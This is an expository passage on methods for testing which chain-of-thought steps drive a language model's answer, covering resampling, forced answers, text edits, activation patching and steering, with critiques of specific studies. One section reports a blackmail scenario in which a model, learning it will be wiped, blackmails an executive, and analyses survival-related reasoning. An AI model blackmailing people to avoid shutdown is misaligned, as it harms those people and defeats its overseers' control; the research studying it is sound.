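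A no-trace baseline, which uses the same suffix after an empty reasoning block, measures how much the model can answer from the prompt alone. If the prompt contains hints, retrieved documents or an answer key, the experimenter can remove them and force answers from the same prefixes again. The experimenter can also search each prefix for the answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports how often the correct answer already appears in the truncated trace. When forced answers are accurate and this rate is low, the model can't simply be copying answers from the trace.

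Free continuations take more compute, but an experimenter can limit them to a few prefixes, such as those just before and after a jump. The experimenter should sample the forced answers at the same temperature as the continuations and record the length of every reply. Eight continuations per prefix give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 18 percentage points when the true rate is 50%. Wang and Zhu cite Hoeffding's inequality to claim that an estimate from eight samples falls within 25 points of the true rate at least 91% of the time, but the inequality guarantees only 26%. The actual chance is about 93% when the true rate is 50%, but the estimate is still too coarse to detect a small change at one step.

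*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) applies several of these checks to how Qwen3 models interpret "some" and "or". People often take "some" to mean "some but not all", and full-length reasoning made the models less likely to do so. This result held for two ways of stopping the model, with an empty reasoning block as the baseline, and with a three-way choice instead of a yes-or-no question. But the direction of the effect depended on where the reasoning stopped. After 128 tokens, the "not all" reading of "some" was 37.2 percentage points more common than with no reasoning, and after 1,024 tokens it was 21.8 points less common. Testing only at 128 tokens would have suggested the opposite of the full-length effect.

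## Resampling the rest of the trace

Resampling compares rollouts with and without a step to measure the step's effect on the answers the model reaches when its reasoning isn't cut short. It uses no suffix or early end marker, so neither can distort the answers. But resampling takes far more computation than forced answering, and the experimenter has to decide what counts as leaving a step out.

### Counterfactual importance

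Bogdan and colleagues leave a sentence out by having the model write another in its place. For sentence i of a finished trace, they do the following.

1. Keep the question and the first i − 1 sentences, and let the model continue to an answer 100 times. Each rollout begins with a replacement for sentence i.
2. Keep sentence i as well, and let the model continue another 100 times.
3. From the first set, discard the rollouts whose replacement means much the same as sentence i.
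4. Compare the answers in the rest of the first set with the answers in the second set.

The second set of rollouts for one sentence is also the first set for the next, so a trace needs about 100 rollouts per sentence instead of 200.

In the third step, a small embedding model turns each sentence into a vector (a list of numbers). Sentences with similar meanings usually get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity and is 1 when the directions are the same. Bogdan and colleagues keep a replacement only if its similarity to the original is below 0.8, the median for all such pairs in their data. About half of all rollouts therefore pass the filter, but the share varies by sentence.

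The counterfactual importance of sentence i is the KL divergence between the two sets of answers:

importance(i) = Σ Pₐ × ln(Pₐ / Qₐ)

Here Pₐ is the share of answer a in rollouts that begin with a sentence different in meaning from sentence i, and Qₐ is its share in rollouts that include sentence i. Forced-answer importance has the same form, but it compares answers the model is made to give immediately. Bogdan and colleagues use the name "resampling importance" for the score without the different-meaning filter.

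The filter can raise line 1's score, as in the invented example of the sum 99² + 99 + 1. In that example, 50% of free continuations from the bare question were correct, and 90% of those that included line 1. If a fifth of the continuations from the bare question begin by restating line 1 in different words, and 90% of these are also correct, then the other four-fifths must be correct 40% of the time, since 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. Without the filter, line 1 scores 0.51. With it, only the other four-fifths count, and the score is 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.9) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.1) ≈ −0.32 + 1.08 ≈ 0.75.

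More generally, suppose a share p of the replacements repeat the sentence's meaning and lead to the same answers as the original. Because KL divergence is convex, the unfiltered score is then at most 1 − p times the filtered one. The unfiltered score therefore cannot exceed the filtered one in this case, although the paper suggests in an appendix that it may overestimate the importance of predictable sentences.

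### Plans and calculations

Bogdan and colleagues used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one of the models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's output. The 20 traces came from ten problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight categories by function. The most common were active computation (33%), fact retrieval (20%), plan generation (16%) and uncertainty management (14%), which includes backtracking. The analysis left out everything after the point where more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer.

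Computation sentences had the highest forced-answer importance, but plans and expressions of uncertainty had higher counterfactual importance than computation or fact retrieval. The constructed six-step example would lead us to expect this. Bogdan and colleagues also found that when the model rewrote a computation sentence, the new sentence often had a similar meaning, whereas rewritten plans and expressions of uncertainty more often differed in meaning.

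Sampling noise probably doesn't explain the ranking. KL divergence is never negative, so chance differences between two sets of rollouts always push it up. If a sentence has no effect and there are two possible answers, the expected score is roughly ½ × (1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the numbers of rollouts in the two sets. That is 0.01 with 100 rollouts in each set and 0.055 if only ten of the first set pass the filter, which is about the point where Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores become unreliable. Computation sentences have fewer rollouts left after filtering, so noise should inflate their scores more than those of plans.

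It is less clear how far the ranking extends beyond these problems. A second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, gave similar results, but DeepSeek had also trained it on R1's output, and it was tested on the same ten questions. *Understanding Reasoning with Thought Anchors and Probes*, the write-up of a five-day training project, applied the method to legal reasoning and found that the most important sentences mostly retrieved facts instead of making plans. Perhaps a model answering a legal question has to choose which fact to bring up, rather than which method to try, as it would in a mathematics problem.

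### Counting the bits of a base-16 number

One of the ten problems is to find how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has when written in binary. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, which suggests 5 × 4 = 20. But 6 is 0110 in binary, and the number's leading zero doesn't count, so the answer is 19. In the trace that Bogdan and colleagues examine most closely, the model first gets 20 and later corrects itself.

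| Sentences | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| 5–8 | The number has five digits, so it has 5 × 4 = 20 bits |
| 9–12 | Is that always true? It seems so, but the result needs checking |
| 13–14 | Another way is to convert the number to decimal and count the bits from there |
| 15–33 | The number is 419,430 in decimal |
| 34–41 | This lies between 2¹⁸ = 262,144 and 2¹⁹ = 524,288, so it has 19 bits |
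| 42–63 | That conflicts with 20, so the model repeats the calculation and gets 19 again |
| 64–73 | The model tries to work out why the two answers differ |

The share of rollouts that ended in 19 fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, as the model reasoned toward 20. It rose sharply at sentence 13, which had the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. Forced answering doesn't detect this change. Bogdan and colleagues report a forced-answer accuracy of 0 at that point, which makes sense because the only answer the model had written by then was 20. The model first gives 19 as its answer at sentence 41, so a forced-answer curve would probably jump there or just before, 28 sentences after the change of plan that led to it.

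The paper lists five of the sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13. Three led to a wrong answer and two to the right one. One of the two that led to the right answer also proposed converting the number to decimal. It repeated sentence 13 in other words, so a filter that compares meaning should remove it. One of the other three began by writing the first digit as 0110, which includes the decisive zero, but the model still got the answer wrong.

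Bogdan and colleagues report that the chance of a correct answer was still falling at sentence 12. A person reading the trace might well have picked that sentence as the turning point, because in it the model proposes checking for a leading zero, which is what it had overlooked.

Sentence 13 made the right answer, 19, much more likely but didn't guarantee it. In a post about the paper, Bogdan and colleagues overstate its effect when they write that it determines the content of all later sentences. The model wrote 19 at sentence 41 but then went back to 20 several times, and the rollouts didn't all end in 19 until after about sentence 73.

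The same rollouts can show which later sentences a step leads to. Bogdan and colleagues compare how often a later sentence, or one with similar wording, appears after the original step and after a replacement with a different meaning. In another problem, the model had to find how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. In the incorrect trace, it subtracted 98 from 187 to get 89, but the correct answer is 90. This line made the model 24 percentage points more likely to remark on how large the difference was, and that remark made it 32 points more likely to decide to go through its steps again. The model had counted 48 fours in the units place instead of 49, but one of its later checks went back to the hundreds place, where its count was right.

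### Advantage and changepoints

The advantage that Du and colleagues use shows whether a step raised or lowered the chance of an answer, which KL divergence does not show. In most of their analyses, that answer is the one the original trace reached, right or wrong. They estimated V from 50 rollouts per step for three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The models answered 180 mathematics questions ten times each with thinking mode off, and the smallest model also answered some of the questions with thinking mode on.

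In one solution to a geometry problem, the model generated two sentences about possible mistakes. The first, at step 220, was about a possible error in its setup of the problem, and it did not change the model's chance of reaching its final answer, which was correct. The second, at step 305, was about whether point A had the wrong coordinates. This led the model to find a sign error, and the chance rose from about 52% to about 94%. The two sentences are similar, and their wording doesn't show that only the second mattered.

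A long trace needs hundreds of such comparisons, and 50 rollouts per step are too few to make each one reliable. Du and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a comparison between two neighboring steps can reliably detect only changes of about 28 percentage points or more. Detecting a 10-point change would take about 392 rollouts per step. They therefore assume that V stays constant between jumps. An algorithm divides the trace into the stretches that best fit the data, with a penalty for each extra jump. A stretch of 25 steps pools 1,250 rollouts, enough to detect a 10-point jump at its edge.

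They call a step consequential if the probability that V changed by more than 10 points is at least 95% and the data place the jump at that step alone. Of the 17,310 jumps that the algorithm proposed, 7,563 met both conditions. They then split the rollouts in half and repeated the analysis. Of the steps labeled consequential in one half, 97% to 99% were also labeled consequential in the other. Only 10% to 36% of the results from step-by-step tests held up.

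The method works less well when V climbs gradually. In simulations where V rose evenly over five steps, the algorithm labeled some step consequential 81% of the time, even though each step contributed equally. Du and colleagues estimate that 4% to 13% of their traces contain such climbs, with the highest rate in thinking mode.

Consequential steps were rare, making up 1.8% of steps for the smallest model with thinking mode off and about 0.5% with it on. These figures leave out many modest effects, because the method detects only about half of 15-point jumps, compared with 96% of 30-point jumps. With thinking mode off, nearly every response to the hard AIME problems still had at least one consequential step, while responses to easier questions were less likely to have one.

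Du and colleagues' results agree only in part with Bogdan and colleagues' ranking. In correct responses, the steps most often consequential were expressions of uncertainty and self-checks with thinking mode off, and computations and expressions of uncertainty with it on. A 1.7-billion-parameter model makes more arithmetic errors than a 14-billion-parameter one, so a correct calculation by the smaller model may be far from certain in advance.

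In incorrect responses, steps that stated the final answer were consequential more often than any other kind of step. Du and colleagues suggest that the model often made up an answer at the end instead of building toward one. In such cases, resampling and forced answering would probably identify the same step.

The researchers also had language models read the traces and guess which steps were consequential. The best model did better than chance, but by their measure it reached only about a ninth of what the noise in the data would have allowed. Models they trained for the task, called critics, did better on incorrect responses. Of the 0.5% of steps that a strong critic rated most important, 55% to 60% were consequential in incorrect responses, compared with 8% to 16% in correct ones.

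Du and colleagues also found that the share of traces in which V for the correct answer was above one-half at every step rose from 24% to 61% with thinking mode on. The model may still have had all the work to do on these problems when it began responding, so describing them as "effectively solved before the response begins", as Du and colleagues do, needs the same caution as Wang and Zhu's claim that a model "knows" its answer early.

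### Two objections and a logical example

Du and colleagues have two objections to the scores that Bogdan and colleagues use. One is that KL divergence hides the direction of a change and can grow because of changes among answers that don't matter. Suppose a step leaves the correct answer at 50% but changes the shares of two wrong answers from 40% and 10% to 10% and 40%. The divergence is 0.42, about as large as for some useful steps, while the advantage for the correct answer is zero. This is a fault only if the experimenter cares about one particular answer. Someone studying how a model's mistakes arise may be looking for this change from one wrong answer to another.

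The other objection is that the filter for similar meanings can leave too few rollouts for a reliable estimate. This happens when a step is nearly certain, because almost every replacement repeats it. Advantage avoids the problem by using all the rollouts, but it gives such a step a score near zero.

Du and colleagues' example of evaluating a logical expression shows how this happens. The expression "(true and false) or false" is false, and one step in evaluating it says that "true and false" is false. If the model had written "true" instead, the whole expression would have come out true, so the step is logically necessary. Suppose the model gets this step right 99.9% of the time and never corrects the error otherwise. V is then 0.999 before the step and 1 after it, so the advantage is only 0.001, even though writing the wrong value would make the final answer wrong.

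Resampling can hardly measure that second effect. In 100 rollouts, the wrong value would appear 0.1 times on average, so nine experiments in ten would not contain it. Even if it did appear, the filter might discard it because the embedding model rated "true and false is true" as too similar to the original. To find out what follows from the wrong value, an experimenter has to write it into the trace.

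Du and colleagues consider the zero correct, because the step did nothing to change where the model was heading. They also prove the relation given earlier between a step's advantage and its gain over the alternatives. They do not use that gain in their experiments, partly because it is hard to decide when two steps count as the same.

A cue in the prompt can make every step in a trace look inconsequential in this way. Du and colleagues gave the smallest model 100 anecdotes by people asking whether they had behaved badly, chosen because readers had strongly agreed that they had. With the plain question, 58% of the traces contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt added that an expert thought the author was not in the wrong, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the expert 95% of the time. In one example, V for the final answer was close to 1 from start to finish, so no step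 could raise it by much, not even one that mentioned the expert. The cue had largely settled the answer before the model wrote anything. The low scores therefore suggest that the answer came from the prompt, but they don't show that the model ignored its reasoning.

An answer that a model can reach in several ways causes a similar problem. Suppose the model can do the sum by factoring or by squaring, and each method succeeds 95% of the time. V is 0.95 whichever it picks, so the choice has an advantage of zero, even though the chosen method produced the answer in that trace. Bogdan and colleagues say their analysis needs refinement to handle such independent sufficient causes.

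### Content that comes back

When a sentence is removed from its trace, a model may write it again later. Counterfactual importance checks only the immediate replacement, so it may measure the effect of delaying an idea instead of removing it. Macar and colleagues studied this in the blackmail scenario, where the model acts as a company's email assistant and learns from the messages that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. They collected 20 traces ending in blackmail from each of four open models.

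They measure how persistently an idea returns by what they call its resilience.

1. Cut the trace before the chosen sentence and let the model continue.
2. In the new text, find the sentence closest in meaning to the original.
3. If the two are similar enough, cut the new text before that sentence and let the model continue from there.
4. Repeat until nothing in the new text is similar enough.

The resilience score is the number of rounds in which the idea comes back. A second score, counterfactual++ importance, uses the same formula as counterfactual importance but includes only rollouts in which the idea never comes back.

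Sentences about the model's own survival had the lowest resilience in all four models, lasting about one to four rounds. The earlier finding that these sentences mattered less than plans comes from counterfactual++ importance, on which they scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. All the categories looked about equally important under ordinary counterfactual importance, so the difference appeared only when the researchers kept the ideas from coming back.

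The high score for plans is partly built into the method, because a model that never writes down a plan to threaten the executive is unlikely to threaten him, whatever would have led to the plan. The low score for survival statements is more informative, because these models blackmailed him about as often even when they never mentioned survival again. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and point out that a model's internal state may differ from what it writes. The result is evidence about the written sentences and doesn't show whether anything like a survival motive was at work inside the model.

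### The choice of replacement

The effect of removing a step depends on what replaces it. Bogdan and colleagues replace it with whatever the model writes instead, weighting each alternative by how often the model writes it. If the alternatives to sentence 13 of the base-16 trace had mostly been other good plans, its score would have been low, even with the sentence and everything after it unchanged.

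Macar and colleagues tested how much the source of an inserted sentence matters. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Sentences that were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in a different context mostly had little effect on how often the model resorted to blackmail. The researchers also sampled many sentences from the model itself at the point of insertion and kept those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail.

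The model computes its next token from the text alone, so the same sentence after the same prefix has the same effect whoever wrote it. The difference must therefore come from the sentences themselves, not from any memory of writing them. The model's own sentences probably fit the context better because it writes them on the spot. The immediate reactions differed less than the outcomes. Just after the insertion, the model changed its plan in 67% of cases with its own sentences and in 62% to 65% with the others.

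### What resampling costs

For an average trace in Bogdan and colleagues' study, resampling takes about 30 million tokens. There are 144 sentences with 100 rollouts each, and on average about half of the trace's 4,208 tokens remain to be written:

144 × 100 × 2,104 ≈ 30.3 million

Forcing 100 ten-token answers at each sentence of a trace takes about 150,000 tokens, roughly 1/200 as many as resampling. Resampling all 20 traces would take some 600 million tokens. These figures count only the text the model writes. The model also has to process each prefix, but software can store that work and reuse it for all the rollouts from the same point. Macar and colleagues name the amount of computation as the main limitation of resampling and consider the method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it runs.

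An experimenter looking for one large change in V can avoid most of this sampling by measuring at every twelfth sentence, then at about four more places within the interval where V changes most. A trace then needs 16 sets of rollouts (about 3.4 million tokens) instead of 144. However, this method can miss a rise and fall in V between two measurements.

In their study of job applications, Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé and resampled only once from each sentence. A single rollout gives almost no information about one sentence, so they grouped sentences of similar meaning from many traces and averaged the results. This gave usable estimates for each kind of sentence. For example, describing the candidate as overqualified made the model more likely to refuse an interview.

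These estimates can differ from simple correlations between sentences and decisions. When the model wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it refused the interview 99% of the time. But the sentence itself had almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning had already made a refusal nearly certain.

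## Editing the text and intervening inside the model

Resampling can't test a mistake that the model almost never makes, so an experimenter has to introduce it, either by editing the text or by changing the model's activations.

The result depends on what happens to the later reasoning. Suppose someone changes line 2 of the trace for the earlier sum, 99² + 99 + 1, from "That is 9,900" to "That is 9,990".

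- **Keep lines 3 and 4.** The model will probably still answer 9,901, because both lines state it.
- **Delete them and let the model continue.** It may write "Adding 1 gives 9,991", or it may check the result and find the error.
- **Delete them and force an answer.** The model will probably give 9,991. Zhao and colleagues' score uses this design.

Keeping the later lines unchanged isolates the direct effect of line 2, and letting the model rewrite them gives the total effect. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) defines the same two effects for AI agents' actions and calls the difference between them the mediated effect, which passes through the later actions.

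### Adding mistakes

In their adding-mistakes test, Lanham and colleagues had a language model rewrite one sentence of a trace to contain an error. They kept the text before that sentence, deleted the text after it, and let the original model continue from the mistake. Then they checked whether the answer changed.

In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four televisions. The task was to find the share of all the people who have at least four, which is 7.2%. The edited trace had 20% in place of 24%. The model continued from the edited trace and calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

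Lanham and colleagues scored the mistakes test as they had scored early answering, by the area over the curve. The mistakes test gave the higher score on all eight tasks, by 0.05 to 0.11. Its scores ranged from 0.07 on ARC Easy, against 0.02 for early answering, to 0.52 on AQuA, the algebra task, against 0.44.

One likely reason is that cutting a trace only removes text, so a model that can answer from the question alone will still do so, while adding a mistake gives the model something misleading to follow. Regenerating the rest of a trace can also change the answer by chance, and the score includes those changes. A control that regenerated the text after the unedited sentence would measure how often this happens.

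The test estimates the total effect of replacing a sentence with a wrong version. This effect can be large even where the forced-answer curve is flat. For example, a wrong figure in the first line of a solution may make the rest of the solution wrong, even though the model could not yet have answered correctly from the right figure.

If the answer stays the same, the result is harder to interpret. The model may not have used the sentence, or it may have used it but corrected the error.

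### How models recover from edits

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tried to separate these cases. They started from correct answers by Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, and changed one step a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the trace. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, they changed a number or an operation. On the other questions they changed the text, for example by confidently asserting a wrong answer. They deleted everything after the edit, let the model continue, and had another language model sort the results.

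| Questions | Ignored the edit | Corrected it in writing | Gave a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The split between ignoring and correcting is unreliable. When Jia and Mu tried four versions of the sorting instructions, the share of recoveries that counted as ignoring the edit ranged from 4% to 89%. The share of wrong answers did not depend on the instructions.

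Jia and Mu attribute the rise in wrong answers almost entirely to the difficulty of the questions. As evidence, they report that changing numbers led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time on a hard arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard, about 16 times the rate on GSM8K. But text edits on the same task led to wrong answers at most 24% of the time, so the kind of edit also matters.

The GSM8K result shows how evidence from an edit can seem to conflict with a forced-answer curve. On problems from the same set, *The Last Word Often Wins* found that small Qwen models could rarely answer after one step, so the curve rose a lot over the trace. Yet a wrong number in a step seldom changed Gemma's answer. The models differ, but the two results are compatible, because a model may need to write out a calculation and still be able to redo it from the question when one line is wrong.

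Reasoning models recover from a wide range of edits. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine of them on problems that all nine could solve. They made seven kinds of edit at five points in each trace, including a paraphrase, a paragraph from Wikipedia, random characters, a wrong step and an invented mathematical fact. They sampled eight continuations after each edit, and on nearly all problems most of the eight were correct. Early edits did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least often.

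Recovery depended mainly on which model continued the trace. When QwQ-32B took over edited traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it got a majority of its continuations right on 97% of problems. When the small model took over QwQ-32B's traces, it got 67%, hardly better than the 65% it reached on its own. A strong model can probably solve the problem again whatever the damaged text contains.

Recovery often began with an expression of doubt. After the invented fact, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right." About 15% of sentences in unedited traces expressed doubt. The rate rose right after an edit and returned to normal within about five sentences. To test whether doubt helps, von Recum and colleagues inserted the word "Wait" after the edit on a set of logic problems. When the edit was the opening of an unrelated trace, inserted a tenth of the way through, the share of problems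 with mostly correct continuations rose by 20.5 percentage points. For other kinds of edit, the gain was about 3 points or less.

Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit, even though it left the content unchanged. It made the text more assertive, and the rate of doubt afterward fell to about 8%. Edits by another model may therefore have an effect through their style as well as content.

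Accuracy also doesn't measure how much extra reasoning a model does to recover. The Wikipedia paragraph made the rest of the reasoning longer in every model, with average increases in trace length from 53% to 665%. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote traces at least four times as long after every kind of edit, including a harmless extra step, so restarting it partway through may have been enough to change its behavior.

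These experiments estimate the total effect of an edit, which can be close to zero even for a step where forced-answer accuracy jumps. A model forced to answer right after the damaged step might well be wrong, but still reach the correct answer when allowed to continue freely.

### The answer-position confound

Other studies corrupt part of a finished trace and keep the rest, to measure that part's direct effect on the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* shows that such tests can mostly detect where the answer is written. It used worked GSM8K solutions that end with a line such as "The answer is 24", and corrupted the first, middle or last third of each by swapping operations and adding one to each number. Qwen 2.5-3B then read the corrupted solution and answered.

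| Part corrupted | Accuracy with the answer line | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96% |
| First third | 98% | 94% |
| Middle third | 97% | 90% |
| Last third | 21% | 92% |

Corrupting the last third of the trace causes a 76-point drop with the answer line in place but only a 4-point drop without it, though the reasoning steps are the same in both versions. The corruption had changed "The answer is 24" to "The answer is 25", and the model mostly copied the corrupted answer. The last third seems to be the only part that matters when the answer line is included, but removing that line leaves the middle third with the largest effect.

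A second experiment varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. The model was right 95% of the time when the reasoning was wrong and the answer line was correct, and 40% of the time when the reasoning was correct and the answer line was wrong. Its accuracy from the question alone was 6%, so it could not have reached either figure without the text.

How often a model follows a wrong answer in the text depends on the model and on where the answer appears. In one test, Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong final line every time, while the 32-billion-parameter version did so 1% of the time. In a comparison of positions, the 7-billion-parameter model followed the wrong answer 59% of the time when it was in the last line and 2% of the time when it was in a header before the question. The header was labeled "Context", which also makes it look less like a conclusion, so position may not be the only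 cause.

Removing the answer line can create new problems. One replacement text, "Therefore. Let me verify this computation.", made the 7-billion-parameter model put a minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers.

Forced-answer accuracy often jumps at the line that states the answer, because the model can copy it from there. Corrupting that line does the most damage for the same reason. If both methods pick out the last line of a trace, their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the important reasoning happened there. In the constructed six-step example, corruption would probably single out step 6, which states the result, and miss step 2, where the model chooses the method.

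The paper presents part of its experiment as a replication of Lanham and colleagues' protocol, but Lanham and colleagues regenerated everything after the mistake, so any original answer line that followed it was replaced. The confound applies most directly to tests that keep the later text.

Deleting sentences raises similar difficulties. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests necessity by removing one sentence at a time and sufficiency by presenting one sentence alone. In one example, GPT-5.4 wrote five steps to judge whether a short text was positive or negative. Removing any one step left the answer unchanged, and any one step alone was enough to produce it. The paper calls such reasoning decorative and applies the same label to Claude Opus, for which necessity was at most 15% on each of six tasks. But the result would be the same if one step could make up for the loss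 of another, as with lines 3 and 4 of the sum, or if the model could answer the question without any written steps.

### Blocking attention to a sentence

Attention suppression leaves the text unchanged and removes the model's access to one sentence of it. Bogdan and colleagues did this as follows.

1. Run the model over a finished trace and record its probabilities for every token.
2. Run it again, but prevent all tokens after the chosen sentence from attending to that sentence, in every layer of the network.
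3. At each later token, compute the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities.
4. Take logarithms and average them over each later sentence.

The result is a score for every pair of sentences that measures how much the later one depends on the earlier one. Because the text is fixed, the score excludes any influence that works by changing what the model writes in between. It still includes indirect influence through activations, because the sentences in between also lose access to the blocked sentence, and this changes the activations that later tokens attend to.

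In the trace about the base-16 number, the method linked sentence 12, which proposes checking the first answer, to sentence 43, where the model notices that its two answers conflict, and to sentence 66, which explains the conflict. Sentence 12 shaped the later text, although it had not raised the chance of a correct answer under either resampling or forced answering.

Bogdan and colleagues compared these scores with the sentence-to-sentence effects they had found by resampling. The rank correlation averaged 0.20 and was positive in 19 of the 20 traces. For sentences fewer than five apart, it was 0.34. They consider these correlations substantial, given that resampling is noisy and measures total effects. The two methods probably agree better at short range because there is less text in between to carry an indirect effect. But a correlation of 0.20 is too low for either method to substitute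 for the other.

The main risk is that the input becomes unnatural. The model never had to continue a text with an inaccessible sentence in the middle during training, so some of the change in its predictions may be a reaction to the gap itself, as Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge.

### Replacing the activations of a stated step

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) used it to test whether the content of a written step affects the answer. Each problem was a chain of two to six lookups among invented words. The prompt listed facts of the form "The r of X is Y", and the model had to write the result of each lookup before giving its answer.

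For each step, the researchers changed one fact in the prompt so that the step would lead to a different word. They ran the model on this version and saved its activations where it wrote the new word. Then they returned to the original problem, replaced the original word's activations with the saved ones, and let the model continue. They counted an effect only if the model switched to the answer that the new word should lead to, because any other change could come from general disruption.

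| Intervention on Qwen3-4B | Changed to the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Patching a stated step (layer 8 of 36) | 76.9% |
| Patching a random position | 11.3% |
| Patching the fact in the prompt (positive control) | 83% |
| Editing the word in the text | 88.2% |

The positive control shows roughly how often patching can work, and patching stated steps worked nearly as often. Patching after the model had given its answer had no effect, as expected. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 54.8%, and its rate fell from 68% with two lookups to 30% with six.

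On the same items, text editing changed the answer more often than patching at layer 8, by 11.4 percentage points. Only editing changed the answer in 111 cases, and only patching did in 14. The gap was widest, at 20 points, on the easiest problems, those with two lookups. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the model causally relies on its stated steps.

Another possible reading is that patching understates the word's effect, since text editing scored above even the positive control. A patch at layer 8 leaves earlier layers' activations unchanged, so the model can still use the original word from those layers when processing later tokens. The word also remains in the text, and the model may copy it from there. Both interventions are causal, but editing changes everything the model computes from the word, while patching changes only what passes through one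 layer.

Because the model continues after the patch, patching estimates a total effect, which can disagree sharply with a forced-answer jump. A model stopped after one of six lookups will probably answer wrong, because it has to do the other five without writing them out, so the jump should come near the end. Yet for Qwen3-4B, the patching rate stayed between 75% and 79% whether the problem had two lookups or six, which would be hard to explain if only the last step mattered.

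### Dating a result and testing its use

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, combined probes with patching on small arithmetic problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". They trained a separate probe for each variable at every token and layer, and counted a value as computed once a probe could predict it with more than 90% accuracy.

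In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes could read B's value reliably only around when the model wrote "B = 5", and A's value only at "A = 6". Before the reasoning began, their best accuracy was 50.5% for B and 17.9% for A. The other eight models showed a similar pattern. A forced answer might be correct slightly earlier than the probe for A, because a model that has written "B = 5" could add 1 while answering.

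Kudo and colleagues then replaced the activations for one equation at a time, in blocks of four layers, with activations from a different problem. They supplied the original text up to the final answer and had the model generate only the answer. Patching the late part of the reasoning often changed the answer, while patching the problem statement had little effect. They call this pattern a recency bias and conclude that the written reasoning is faithful to the answer.

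The recency bias is partly a result of the experiment's design. Because "A = 1 + 5" is still in the text, the model can finish the sum even if the activations of earlier equations have been changed. The experiment therefore estimates direct effects, which are concentrated in the last lines for much the same reason as in the corruption tests. When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane let their model rewrite the later steps, they found that early steps had large effects.

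### Steering toward another answer

An experimenter has to change a model's activations to test whether the model uses what a probe reads from them. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* does this, using activations from before any reasoning to guide the changes. It tests five small models, none specially trained to reason, on four kinds of two-option question, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible.

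The probe is the difference between the model's average activation on questions it goes on to answer "yes" and its average on questions it goes on to answer "no", both taken at the last token before the reasoning. A new question's score is how closely its activation points in this direction. On three of the tasks, the scores separated the two answers well, with an AUC above 0.9 in all but one case (1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance). On logical deduction, where reasoning generally improved accuracy most, the AUC was only 0.69 to 0.88.

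The experimenters steered the models by adding a multiple of this direction to the activations at every generated token. This changed answers more often than adding a random direction of the same size. At high strengths, the random direction changed about half the answers, as random guessing would. In one case, a steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and drew the conclusion that followed from this. In other cases, the model still stated the facts correctly but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

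Steering turns a correlation into a causal test, but this experiment estimates only the total effect of the added direction. The direction acts on both the reasoning and the final answer tokens, so it may partly push the model toward "yes" or "no" at the last moment. The paper acknowledges this and suggests steering only during the reasoning. The experiment does not show that the answer was settled in advance, or which step mattered.

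Steering doesn't always change a model's behavior, even when probes can predict that behavior. The paper had little success in changing a reasoning model's answers. Jia and Mu could predict from activations whether Gemma would ignore, correct or follow an edit, but adding a single direction did not change its response. Using eight directions at once changed the response in about a quarter of the cases where Gemma had followed the edit.

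Two text interventions in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* also show that a trace can matter even when the answer is available early. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis, which is close to forcing an answer at the start, changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 model-task combinations. Replacing it with reasoning toward the wrong answer changed more than half of every model's answers on one task, spotting anachronisms. A forced-answer curve for that task would start high and have little room to jump, but the text could still change the answer.

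### Making the model forget a step

In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) use a method called interventional step credit, which changes the model's weights instead of its text or activations. They want to avoid two problems with text edits. A model can repair an edit when it regenerates the rest of the trace, and any later steps that remain may repeat what the edit removed.

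1. Cut the trace just before step n, force an answer, and call it a.
2. Train a copy of the model to be less likely to write step n at that point, while keeping its predictions on other traces about the same.
3. Give both models the same prefix, without step n, and measure how confident each is in a.

The score is the size of the change in confidence:

credit(n) = | L(a | prefix, original model) − L(a | prefix, altered model) |

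Here L is the average log-probability of the tokens in a. A model may already anticipate its next step when it answers early. If so, damaging its ability to produce that step should disturb the answer.

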